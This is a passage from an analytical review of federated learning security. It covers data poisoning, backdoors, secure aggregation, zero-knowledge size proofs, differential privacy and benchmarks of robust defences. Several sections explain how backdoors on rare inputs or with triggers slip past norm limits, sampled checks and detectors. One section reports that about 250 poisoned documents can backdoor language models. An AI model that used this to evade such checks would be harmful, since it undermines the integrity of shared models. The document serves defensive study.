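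Experiments usually involve far more attackers. With 200 malicious clients in 1,000, the share that Mouri and colleagues used, the same detector would flag 190 malicious clients and 40 honest ones, so 83% of its flags would be correct. A detector that is precise in such a test may be wrong about most of the clients it flags when attackers are rare.

Excluding a client only after it has been flagged in two different rounds would remove most random false alarms, but the detector may flag some honest clients every time because their patients are unusual. If every error were random, 9 malicious clients and 2.5 honest ones would be flagged twice, and 78% of the accusations would be right. Suppose instead that the detector always flags 25 honest clients with unusual patients, and its other false alarms are random. After two rounds, the server would exclude about 35 clients: 9 malicious ones, the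 25 with unusual patients, and perhaps one other. Only 26% of the accusations would then be right.

### Who loses when the server is wrong

Losing a random 5% of honest updates would do little harm, because the remaining clients have similar data. Losing the same few clients in every round, however, removes their patients from the training data. The finished model may then work poorly for those patients, as it did for the WOW Airlines planes, with little change in overall accuracy.

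The exclusion can also reinforce itself. As training goes on, the model improves for the included hospitals and their gradients shrink. It does not improve as much for an excluded children's hospital, whose gradients stay large and so look even more unusual in the next round.

GShield can exclude honest clients before any attacker appears. During its safe rounds, when all clients are assumed to be honest, the server still splits them into two groups and trains only on the larger one. A minority of clients with different data may therefore be left out of both the model and the profile the server uses to decide who may contribute later. Sameera and colleagues describe the smaller group as outliers and "low-quality" updates, but an update can also be unusual because the client's patients are different.

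EnCAgg's artificial points are meant to bring such clients back. In a test on news recommendation with 10% malicious clients, removing the generator of these points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points. The generator may have brought back few clients, or bringing them back may have had little effect on an average over all users. GShield, EnCAgg and XFED all evaluate defences mainly by the finished model's performance, so their main results do not show which honest clients were excluded.

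A consortium of five hospitals can treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Before deciding whether to exclude Hospital E, it could temporarily lower the hospital's weight, ask an independent radiologist to reread a sample of scans on site, and measure accuracy separately for children. The operator of a phone keyboard cannot investigate 59 anonymous phones this way, and would have to choose a threshold knowing that most of the people it excludes have done nothing wrong.

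## What happens when the updates are hidden as well?

The detectors so far compare the clients' individual updates. But an update can reveal the data behind it, which federated learning was meant to keep private. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard model that predicts the next word. It commonly has at least one parameter per word whose gradient is zero unless the user typed that word. The server could therefore tell which words a user recently typed from the non-zero gradients. In the one-parameter model from earlier, the update reveals the client's exact share of positive labels.

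Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In the keyboard example, the server would learn that somebody typed a word, but not who.

### How the masks cancel

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 90. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second clients agree on 40, the first and third on 60, and the second and third on 30.

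| Client | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | +40, +60 | 105 |
| Second | 7 | −40, +30 | −3 |
| Third | 90 | −60, −30 | 0 |
| Sum | 102 | 0 | 102 |

The server receives 105, −3 and 0, which add up to the true total. In general, client $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji} \pmod R$$

where $x_i$ is its value and $m_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$. Numbers wrap around at $R$, like hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be anything and reveals nothing by itself. A real update needs a mask for every parameter. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair agrees on a short seed and generates the masks from it. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 clients, about a million parameters and 16-bit values, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as without masking.

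If the first client loses its connection before sending anything, the other two values add up to −3 instead of 97, because nothing cancels the 40 and the 60. To prepare for this, the clients split their secrets into shares and distribute them. The server can recover a secret if it has enough shares, but fewer reveal nothing about it. It collects shares from the remaining clients, reconstructs the two masks and adds 100 to the sum, which gives 97.

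This repair creates a new risk. If the first client was only slow, its 105 may arrive after the server has reconstructed that client's masks, and the server could then work out the 5. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own. Honest clients help the server reconstruct either a client's pairwise masks or its second mask, but never both.

*LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing masks as a major bottleneck when there are many clients. In the SecAgg+ protocol, each client shares masks with only a few others. *DisAgg* (2026) reports that this cuts the server's communication and checking from order $N^2$ to order $N \log N$ for $N$ clients.

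Secure aggregation also gives less privacy in a small group. If four of the five hospitals shared their updates with the server, it could subtract them from the sum and recover the fifth hospital's update.

### What the server can no longer check

The client with the extreme value sent 0, the least conspicuous of the three numbers. The median of the masked values is also 0, but this doesn't reveal the median of the real ones. Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLTrust also need individual updates, so the server can only compute a plain sum. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that because masking fully hides local models, an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters.

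A client can also disrupt the sum without changing its own update, by using one mask in its message and giving the other clients shares of a different mask. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result when clients cheat.

Some defences need only the sum of the clients' updates. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions one that applies only the largest changes in the aggregate and sets the rest to zero. Another trains several models on random subsets of the clients and decides each prediction by a vote among the models. Neither identifies the client that sent a poisoned update.

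### Proving that an update is small

A client can prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing it. This makes norm bounding possible under secure aggregation. In RoFL, it works as follows:

1. The client sends a commitment to each parameter of its update. The main part of a commitment to a value $x$ is $C(x,r)=g^x h^r$, where $r$ is a secret random number and $g$ and $h$ are public. The commitment hides $x$, and the client cannot later claim that it contained another value.
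2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof that every committed value is within the allowed range.
3. The server checks the proofs and multiplies the commitments. Multiplying powers of $g$ adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the updates. RoFL uses the masks as the random numbers, so the server can also check that they cancel.

With a limit of 10, the clients holding 5 and 7 can produce a valid proof and the client holding 90 cannot. The server learns that the third value is too large, but not what it is.

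Limiting the length of the whole update takes more work than limiting each parameter. The client also commits to the square of every parameter and proves that the squares add up to less than the squared limit. But numbers wrap around here too. If they wrapped at 1,000, the square of 32 would count as 24 instead of 1,024, so a large value could pass as a small one. RoFL therefore also requires a range proof for every parameter.

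The server also has to choose a limit, and one that suits the first rounds is too high later because honest updates usually shrink as training converges. Lycklama and colleagues have the clients report the lengths of their updates openly and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. False reports cannot move the median far as long as most clients are honest. In the earlier example, where the hospitals send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 4.0, the limit would be 1.65. If the 4.0 comes from an honest specialist, the rule cuts its contribution by more than half, and the mean falls from 1.66 to 1.19.

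EIFFeL supports a wider range of checks. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares, and the other clients verify the proof together without seeing the update. They can run any test of a single update that uses only additions, multiplications and public parameters. For example, they can test whether the update points in a similar direction to one computed from public data. An error-correcting code handles false answers from dishonest verifiers, but the security theorem requires fewer than $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ malicious clients. Under that limit, a consortium of five hospitals can't tolerate any malicious members, and it would need seven hospitals to tolerate one.

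The systems also differ in what happens after a failed check. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object that RoFL has to abandon the round, so an attacker could stop training by repeatedly sending invalid updates. EIFFeL removes the invalid update and continues. A robust version of ACORN does the same by searching for the cheating clients over several exchanges of messages. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) calculates that this version usually needs 9 to 13 exchanges with 1,000 clients. The system it proposes always takes three, which helps when clients are phones, because some may disconnect during each exchange.

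The table gives the reported costs for one client in one round. The hardware differed, so the comparison is only rough.

| System | Parameters | Client's computing time | Data per client | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 | 154–157 s | 51–75 MB | abandons the round |
| EIFFeL, 100 clients | 10,000 | about 11 s | 132 MB | removes the update |
| ACORN, robust version | about 16,000 | about 9 s (estimate) | not reported | removes the update |
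| Armadillo | about 16,000 | about 15 s | 0.66 MB | removes the update |

RoFL's uploads were 48 to 72 times as large as unprotected ones. EIFFeL's 132 MB is for a model with only 10,000 parameters, whose unprotected update would take about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per number. EIFFeL's overhead also grows with the square of the number of clients. To use EIFFeL on an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed its updates to 10,000 numbers, and accuracy fell by about 7%. The ACORN figure is an estimate. Its designers did not implement the robust version, so Ma and colleagues counted its operations and timed those.

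To save time, the server in RoFL can check only a random sample of the parameters, chosen after the client has committed to its update. If at least 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 of them has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of missing the violation. Sampling reduced the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. With sampling, a full training round for the 273,000-parameter model took six times as long as with secure aggregation alone, and accuracy was 85% instead of 86%. But a sample of 3,700 out of 262,000 would miss a client that had altered only ten parameters about 87% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but think that an attack through so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated.

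*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different shortcut, used in a system called RiseFL. The server picks a few random directions, and each client proves how far its update extends along them. A long update is likely to extend far along at least some of them, so these measurements give an estimate of its length. An update slightly over the length limit may pass, but longer updates are less likely to.

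Zhu and colleagues report that RiseFL's clients work up to 28 times faster than ACORN's, 53 times faster than RoFL's and 164 times faster than EIFFeL's. These ratios depend heavily on the test conditions. In the same paper, EIFFeL needs 161 seconds to generate and verify proofs for 10,000 parameters, but EIFFeL's designers measured about 11 seconds of client time for a model of that size.

Size checks take much less work with two servers that do not share what they receive. A client could split 90 into 250 and −160 and send one number to each server. *PINE* (2023) describes a length check for such a system that adds little communication at 10,000 parameters and a negligible amount for large models. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) shows that, with a similar check, a client is very unlikely to be able to shift the sum by more than the size limit. Lycklama and colleagues report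 from conversations with companies that organisations have struggled to set up such independent servers. Five hospitals might find it easier, since two of them could run one server each, but the other three would have to trust those two not to collude.

### Why a well-aimed backdoor stays under the limit

Ma and colleagues guarantee that malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their values within the permitted range. Hospital E's flipped labels may produce an update of normal length, in which case the hospital can truthfully prove that the update is within the limit.

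Lycklama and colleagues tested what an attacker can still do, using handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and CIFAR-10 photographs with 40. Without a limit on update size, one malicious client could install a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update. The limit prevented this, and it also stopped one malicious client per round from installing a backdoor on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars. That attack's success rate stayed below 10% throughout training.

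Rare inputs gave a different result. With the same limit and one attacker in every round, the attack success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for sevens written in the European style, and after 500 rounds for Southwest Airlines planes. As with the edge-case backdoors described earlier, few honest clients have examples that would correct the error. If no other client's updates counteract the attack, one client in 30 whose updates always point in the same direction moves the average by $75/30 = 2.5$ times the size limit over 75 rounds.

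Attacks that the limit had stopped began to work when Lycklama and colleagues added a small artificial trigger to common inputs, so an attacker does not need naturally rare inputs.

They argue that such persistent attacks are unlikely among phones, because the server selects clients at random. An attacker would need to control more than 1% of the clients, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. A hospital in a consortium takes part in every round, so a malicious one could mount the persistent attack that the size limit does not stop. The limit therefore protects a phone network much better than a consortium.

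### Showing the server sums of small groups

The server could also divide the clients into groups and see each group's sum separately. Suppose six clients hold 5, 7, 90, 6, 4 and 8, and the server pairs them in that order. The sums are 12, 96 and 12, so the second pair is unusual, but the server cannot tell which of the two clients is responsible.

Changing the groups would narrow it down but reduce privacy. If the values stayed the same and the server received the sum for each possible pair of the first three clients, it would have 12, 97 and 95, and could calculate all three values. Real updates change from round to round, which makes this harder, but repeated regrouping still reveals more about each client.

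Larger groups protect privacy better but also make attackers harder to detect. In the average of $s$ updates, one client's deviation shrinks by a factor of $s$, while independent noise from honest clients shrinks only by $\sqrt{s}$. In groups of ten, an attacker is therefore about three times harder to distinguish from noise. One malicious client also contaminates its whole group. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the clients are randomly split into groups of ten, only about a third of the groups would contain no malicious client. The median of the group sums would then usually come from a contaminated group.

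### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

Cryptographic methods can also compute a robust rule without showing the server the individual updates. Secure multi-party computation splits each update into shares so that several parties can calculate with it together. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists BREA and ByzSecAgg as systems that combine multi-party computation with rules similar to Multi-Krum. ShieldFL uses homomorphic encryption and compares the directions of updates.

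Robust rules take a lot of computation to run this way because they depend on comparisons. An ordinary sorting program takes different steps depending on which numbers are larger, so anyone who could see those steps would learn something about the numbers. A secure version must therefore take the same steps whatever the data are, and often has to do as much work as the worst case requires. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid the problem in their system by letting the server see the updates.

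Checking hidden updates can be slow, as it is with BREA. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared BREA with EIFFeL on a model with 1,000 parameters, with 10% of the clients trying to corrupt the training. With 50 clients, EIFFeL took 1.1 seconds per round and BREA took 2.5 times as long. With 250 clients, EIFFeL took 10.4 seconds and BREA took 18.5 times as long, or more than three minutes. BREA has to compare every pair of clients, and every client takes part in those comparisons.

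BREA also reveals the distances between updates. If three clients' updates are 5, 7 and 90, the distances are 2, 83 and 85. If the server colludes with the client that holds 5, it can work out that the other two hold either 7 and 90 or 3 and −80. With thousands of parameters, far more combinations of updates fit the same distances, but the distances still show which hospitals have similar updates, and so perhaps similar patients.

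### How differential privacy limits both harm and detection

Differential privacy can defend against poisoning without identifying the attacker. Clipping limits how far one client can move the average, and noise masks the remaining effect. Suppose training produces a certain backdoor with probability $p$ when every client is honest. If one client turns malicious, the definition given earlier limits the new probability to $e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$. For $p=1\%$, $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the limit is about 2.7%.

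The limit for several colluding clients follows by replacing honest clients with malicious ones one at a time. Each replacement multiplies the previous limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds $\delta$, so for $k$ clients

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}p + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

In the example, two colluding clients raise the limit to 7.4%, three to 20% and four to 55%. With five it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Five clients may still fail to install a backdoor, because the actual probability may be far below the limit. The $\varepsilon$ of 9.22 in the Stack Overflow experiment would be too large to give a useful limit in this example, even for one malicious client.

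The guarantee also has to cover a whole client, not just one person's record. Protecting individual patients takes less noise, but a hospital that poisons all 2,000 scans counts as a group of 2,000 records. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per scan, $k\varepsilon$ is 20, which again makes the limit useless.

Under secure aggregation, each client clips its own update, so a malicious client can skip this step. *PRECAD* (2021) addresses this by splitting each update between servers that jointly check its length without seeing the update. It then uses differential privacy to limit what the aggregate reveals.

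The same inequality that limits harm also limits detection. Suppose each client adds enough noise to make its messages differentially private before sending them. For any detector that sees only those messages, if $\alpha$ is the chance of flagging a client with clean data, the chance of flagging the same client with poisoned data is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no detector could catch more than about 14% of the data poisoners. In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, fewer than 3% of the flagged clients would be malicious. The bound assumes that poisoners add noise to their updates as instructed, so it doesn't limit detection of a client that sends a falsified update without the noise.

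A server that receives individual updates and adds the noise only after combining them can still run its detector first, but then the updates are not hidden from the server. If an investigator later has only the differentially private model, the inequality limits what she can infer from it about any one client.

Having each client add its own noise also reduces accuracy much more than having the server add noise once to the sum. To protect its own message, each of $n$ clients needs about as much noise as the server would add to the whole sum, so the total noise is $\sqrt{n}$ times larger. For the earlier example with 200,000 parameters and 5,000 phones, the noise in the average rises from about 9% of the maximum update length to more than six times that length. Lycklama and colleagues consider this approach impractical in many situations. Secure aggregation can reduce this loss of accuracy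 because the server sees only the sum, so each client needs to add only a small part of the noise.

Even well-placed noise affects some people more than others. Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against backdoors on rare inputs, because it makes the model less able to memorise unusual examples. But it also makes correct examples of rare cases harder to learn. If Hospital E has almost all the children's scans, a strong privacy guarantee at the level of whole hospitals means the model must come out nearly the same without those scans.

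## How well do the defences hold up under realistic conditions?

Most experiments described so far gave the attacker between 5% and 60% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that no real attacker could control so many phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million devices. For cross-device training, they proposed limits of 0.1% of clients with poisoned data and 0.01% with falsified updates. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had typically assumed 20% to 50%.

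The limit for falsified updates is lower because the attacker has to break into each phone. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at about $25 each. The attacker would also have to get past Android's malware and abuse checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with this much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a larger share of phones, but could probably take over the server as well.

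These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones in a working system.

### Plain averaging with very few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated training at these rates, with 25 or 50 clients per round and no defence. Their datasets included Purchase, a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | Clients | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% falsify their updates |
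|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that plain averaging is far more robust in practice than earlier papers had claimed. Its FEMNIST figures are uncertain, however, because the introduction and results section differ on which attack does more harm. The introduction gives the numbers in the table, but the results section starts from 82.3% and reports a loss of about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 points from falsified updates.

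The scoring also favours plain averaging. The paper scores each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, a single large falsified update can ruin the model and prevent further learning. If that happened in round 300, the score would still be the best accuracy from the first 299 rounds.

In the FEMNIST simulation, 0.01% of the clients is three or four attackers, and the server picks 50 of the 34,000 clients each round. A round therefore has about a 0.5% chance of including an attacker, and the chance of selecting at least one over 500 rounds is about 92%. An operator would probably notice that the model had collapsed and could go back to a saved copy, so the attack might delay training rather than reduce the model's accuracy. However, somebody would have to monitor the training and keep good copies throughout, because an attacker could be selected in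 any round.

Real rounds can be much larger. The Japanese keyboard model described earlier trained on 6,500 phones per round. At the same attacker rate of 0.01%, about 48% of its rounds would include at least one attacker, and a model trained with plain averaging would rarely make much progress before collapsing again. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that this attack on plain averaging gets stronger as the server selects more clients.

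The evidence that simple defences are enough is stronger than the evidence that no defence is needed. With 1% of clients malicious, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings. In a longer test, where 0.1% of clients falsified updates over 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected and norm bounding lost less than 5%. Rounds with more phones are also less of a problem for norm bounding, because each phone has less influence on the average.

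They also recommend limiting how many examples each client may train on. Their strongest data-poisoning attacks gave each malicious client 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, whereas an honest client had about 20 to 50. The phone's training software could enforce the limit, because a data poisoner does not control that software.

### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

If attackers are rare, most training runs will pay for a defence they did not need. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this cost on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and no attackers:

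| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging, trimmed mean, norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Divide-and-Conquer (DnC) | 86.1% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum keeps only one client's update, which lowered accuracy by almost 40 points. The worst attack on CIFAR-10 at the proposed rates lowered accuracy under plain averaging by 3.7 points, so switching to Krum for protection would have reduced accuracy about ten times as much as the attack did.

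Shejwalkar and colleagues consider Multi-Krum and similar rules too computationally demanding for rounds of up to 5,000 phones, whereas norm bounding takes about as long as plain averaging. Norm bounding therefore looks like the sensible default for a phone network where the concern is a general loss of accuracy.

### Three gaps in the reassuring result

The 2021 experiments did not test backdoors, so they do not show whether backdoors are a serious threat to phone networks. In the RoFL tests described earlier, a limit on update size did not stop backdoors on rare inputs, but the attacker took part in every round, which few phones could do.

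The cost estimate also depends on each client being a real device. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the system is protected against sybils, and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before deploying federated learning. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves the problem for the device checks to solve. The paper cites a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. If a fake client costs almost nothing, the price of a $25 phone is not a useful guide to what an attacker can afford.

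The third gap concerns training across organisations (cross-silo training), where Shejwalkar and colleagues consider falsified updates impractical because banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. An attacker would have to break into an institution and keep its access, or the institution itself would have to risk legal liability. They therefore tested only poisoned data, in a simulation with 50 silos where a small share of users supplied bad data. Even plain averaging was unaffected, whether those users were spread evenly across the silos or concentrated in a few.

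Neither arrangement resembles five hospitals with a fault at one of them. If Hospital E's import script swaps every label, a fifth of the consortium's data is wrong, and no contract will prevent the mistake. Shejwalkar and colleagues rightly call it unrealistic for 20% or more of clients to be bad when the clients are phones, but in a consortium of five, one faulty member is already 20%.

### Tests that make a defence look better or worse than it is

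*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examined how 50 papers tested their defences and found six recurring weaknesses. In the table, FedSGD refers to federated learning in which clients take one step per round.

| Choice in the experiment | Share of papers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the MNIST digits | about 30% | The task is so easy that a model may survive the attack without help |
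| IID data | about 50% | Bad updates are easier to spot when honest ones are alike |
| FedSGD | about 40% | Training takes longer, so attackers get more rounds |
| No cross-device test | 76% | The defence may not work with many clients who rarely return |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise | about 40% | A stronger attack might get through |
| No accuracy for individual clients | 96% | An average can hide harm to a few clients |

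These choices bias the results in different directions. Easy data and weak attacks make a defence look stronger, while slow training gives the attacker an advantage it would not have against a modern system. A cross-device test can make a defence look unnecessary. When Khan and colleagues trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts, selecting 50 users per round, their attack had no effect even on plain averaging, which includes no defence.

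The last row of the table may matter most to the five hospitals. Only two of the 50 papers reported how well the model worked for individual clients. In the other 48, a defence could exclude the hospital that treats most of the children and still score well. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each client and each class. Accuracy by client would reveal this exclusion if someone at the excluded hospital measured it on correctly labelled scans.

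*Decoding FL Defenses* is not an independent check on the 2021 paper, because Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr worked on both. It also shares the earlier paper's focus on untargeted attacks, which it calls much stronger than targeted ones because they affect every input. By that measure, a backdoor that makes the model misread only children's scans is a weak attack, though a hospital might well fear it most. Most of the experiments also return to 20% malicious clients, a figure Khan and colleagues chose to make their results comparable with earlier work.

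Raj P V and colleagues add that results are hard to compare across papers because the datasets, the way data is divided among clients and the attack setup all differ. A defence that scores 80% in one paper may not be better than one that scores 70% in another.

### The same attacks against seventeen defences

Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of attacks was cited earlier, tried to solve this problem with a benchmark called FLPoison. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, using two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, 2,040 combinations in all. Every client took part in every round, which resembles a consortium more than a phone network.

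The table shows results for one-step training. The accuracy figures are averages over eight attacks that falsify updates. The attack success rates are averages over seven attacks that poison data, some of which also tamper with training. In each cell the first number is for IID data and the second for non-IID data.

| Defence | Accuracy on MNIST, falsified updates | Attack success rate on CIFAR-10, poisoned data |
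|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% → 47.0% | 72.2% → 62.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% → 88.3% | 48.5% → 45.9% |
| DnC | 95.1% → 66.1% | 16.6% → 26.4% |
| FLAME | 94.4% → 55.0% | 12.3% → 17.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% → 52.3% | 53.2% → 54.0% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% → 61.8% | 54.0% → 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% → 39.8% | 80.5% → 52.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% → 46.0% | 9.1% → 8.8% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 52.1% → 26.4% | 75.4% → 68.9% |

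Under attack, FLTrust, DnC, FLAME and the median all kept accuracy above 90% with IID data, but only FLTrust stayed close to that level with non-IID data. Non-IID data alone explains little of the drop, because without an attack the average accuracy across the defences was 96.9% with IID data and 93.7% with non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data, whether the attacker falsifies updates or poisons data.

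Even that may be optimistic for hospitals. In the benchmark's non-IID data, clients differ in their mix of labels and amount of data. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have paid much less attention to clients whose inputs look different or are of poorer quality, as at a hospital with an old scanner.

The best defence also differs between the two columns. FLTrust preserved accuracy best, but attackers still caused the errors they wanted on nearly half of the CIFAR-10 inputs they targeted. Multi-Krum kept that rate below 10%, but it did slightly worse than no defence when attackers falsified updates on MNIST. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't choose a defence from one column alone.

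FLAME comes closest to a compromise when the data are IID, and Zhang and colleagues recommend including it, but it collapsed in the XFED experiments described earlier. Those experiments used a different attack and possibly a different version of FLAME, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. They do show that a defence's good average over 15 attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against another attack.

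FLTrust had an advantage in the benchmark because the server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Five hospitals might not find trusted data that matches their own so closely.

Bucketing did badly, but the benchmark combined it with Krum rather than with centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues recommend. The score therefore applies only to bucketing with Krum.

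### Weak attacks that turned out to be strong

Random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging attacks in FLPoison, though Khan and colleagues regard them as naive attacks from which we learn little about a defence. Random noise lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%, while the more careful attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered it only to 70.1%.

The averages include many defences that a crude attack can overwhelm. A subtle attack gives up some of its force to stay hidden, which gains nothing if the defence would not have detected a stronger attack. Its strength also has to be adjusted to the task, so the name of an attack is not enough to judge how hard a test was. Zhang and colleagues say that the automatic setting for *A Little Is Enough* was too weak on CIFAR-10, but in the EnCAgg experiments an attack of the same name cut FLTrust's accuracy on that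 dataset by about 24 points.

A convincing evaluation needs both crude attacks and attacks designed to beat the defence being tested. Crude attacks show whether a defence can survive gross faults, which matters to a consortium whose main risk may be broken software. Attacks designed for that defence come closer to the worst case. FLPoison includes some attacks that adapt to a defence, but Zhang and colleagues did not design a new attack for each of the 17 defences, so its scores should be treated as upper limits on how well they would do against a determined opponent.

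The share of attackers changed the defences' ranking less than one might expect. In a follow-up with 50 clients and the MNIST digits, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24. When the attackers sent falsified updates, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. FLTrust and DnC did worst when the attackers poisoned data instead.

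On a small network, most of the simple robust rules took 15 to 53 times as long to run as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long, FoolsGold 1,634 times and DeepSight 1.7 million times. Plain averaging is so quick that a consortium could tolerate most of these delays, but an operator combining thousands of updates per round might not. FoolsGold and DeepSight also failed to run in some of the CIFAR-10 tests, because settings chosen for other tasks did not work there.

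### Does splitting a backdoor make it stronger?

Many papers test their defences against a *distributed backdoor*, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger and the finished model responds to the whole trigger. The original study reported that four such attackers were more effective than one attacker using the complete trigger, and that their backdoor lasted longer and was harder to detect.

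*SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) points out that this comparison changes both the trigger and the number of attackers. The split attack uses four clients instead of one, so it submits more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors that the paper reviews compared a split trigger with a complete one while keeping the number of attackers the same.

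They made that comparison themselves in 875 training runs. Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the attack success rate in every case, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had been tuned equally. Splitting brought no gain when the pieces kept their original, compact arrangement. Some other arrangements raised the rate and also made the backdoor harder to remove from the finished model. The aggregation defences in the tests filtered out split and complete triggers about equally well.

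In one setting, a single attacker who poisoned the model four times came within 6.1 points of what four attackers achieved. Hospital E could therefore do almost as much damage alone, by taking part repeatedly, as several colluding hospitals. The result is more reassuring for phones, since each one contributes only once or twice.

Earlier experiments often had the attackers take part together. In the original study's multi-round image tests, for example, every attacker took part in every round. A large phone network selects clients at random. Lian and colleagues cite a benchmark called BackFed, which found the attack weaker under random selection because the attackers no longer appeared together.

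An attacker who appears only briefly also needs the backdoor to survive later honest training. Twelve of the 19 studies do not report what happens after the last poisoned update. In those that do, the results varied with the task. One attack still worked on 99.5% of the chosen MNIST inputs after 120 rounds of honest training, but on only 57.8% of the chosen inputs from a set of traffic signs. Success measured while the attacker is still active is therefore weak evidence of how well the backdoor will work after the attacker's phone has left.

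Lian and colleagues also found that models trained on separate pieces of the trigger did not need the whole trigger. At the median, the best single piece was 86% as successful as the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. If the full trigger worked on 90% of the chosen inputs, for example, the best piece might work on about 77%. A defence could therefore block the full trigger but leave a working piece behind, and testing only the full trigger would not reveal it. None of 15 papers that used the original attack as a baseline had tested the pieces separately.

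These experiments tested only visible patches on pictures, so they do not show what would happen with semantic backdoors, such as one that causes errors on scans from one manufacturer's machine. Semantic backdoors cannot be split into pieces the way a patch can.

### A percentage may be the wrong measure

Experiments on language models suggest that thresholds such as 0.1% can be misleading, because an attacker may not need a certain share of the training. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size they tested.

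If an attack still needs only 250 poisoned documents as the dataset grows, the percentage it needs falls, from 0.025% of a million documents to 0.000025% of a billion. A developer who considered anything below 0.1% harmless would be wrong in both cases, and by a wider margin with the larger dataset. Vega Barbas and colleagues, in the medical review mentioned earlier, also express the danger as a number of images rather than a percentage.

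The 250-document study did not use federated learning, so its figure does not carry over directly. In ordinary training, each document counts about as much as any other, but in federated learning a document's effect depends on which client holds it. If all 250 documents were on one phone, that phone could influence the model only once or twice. If they were spread over 250 phones, each phone's honest text would dilute its poisoned document. But Hospital E could train on 250 poisoned records in every round and contribute a fifth of the average.

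A useful threshold for federated learning would therefore have to account for how many poisoned updates reach the model, how much weight each has, and how long honest training continues afterwards. Lian and colleagues similarly argue that exposure depends on the sequence of malicious updates rather than on the share of malicious clients. Two systems with 0.1% malicious clients can receive very different numbers of poisoned updates. If 50 phones take part in each of 500 rounds, the model receives about 25 poisoned updates. With 6,500 phones per round over 3,000 rounds, it receives about 19,500, although each has much less weight.

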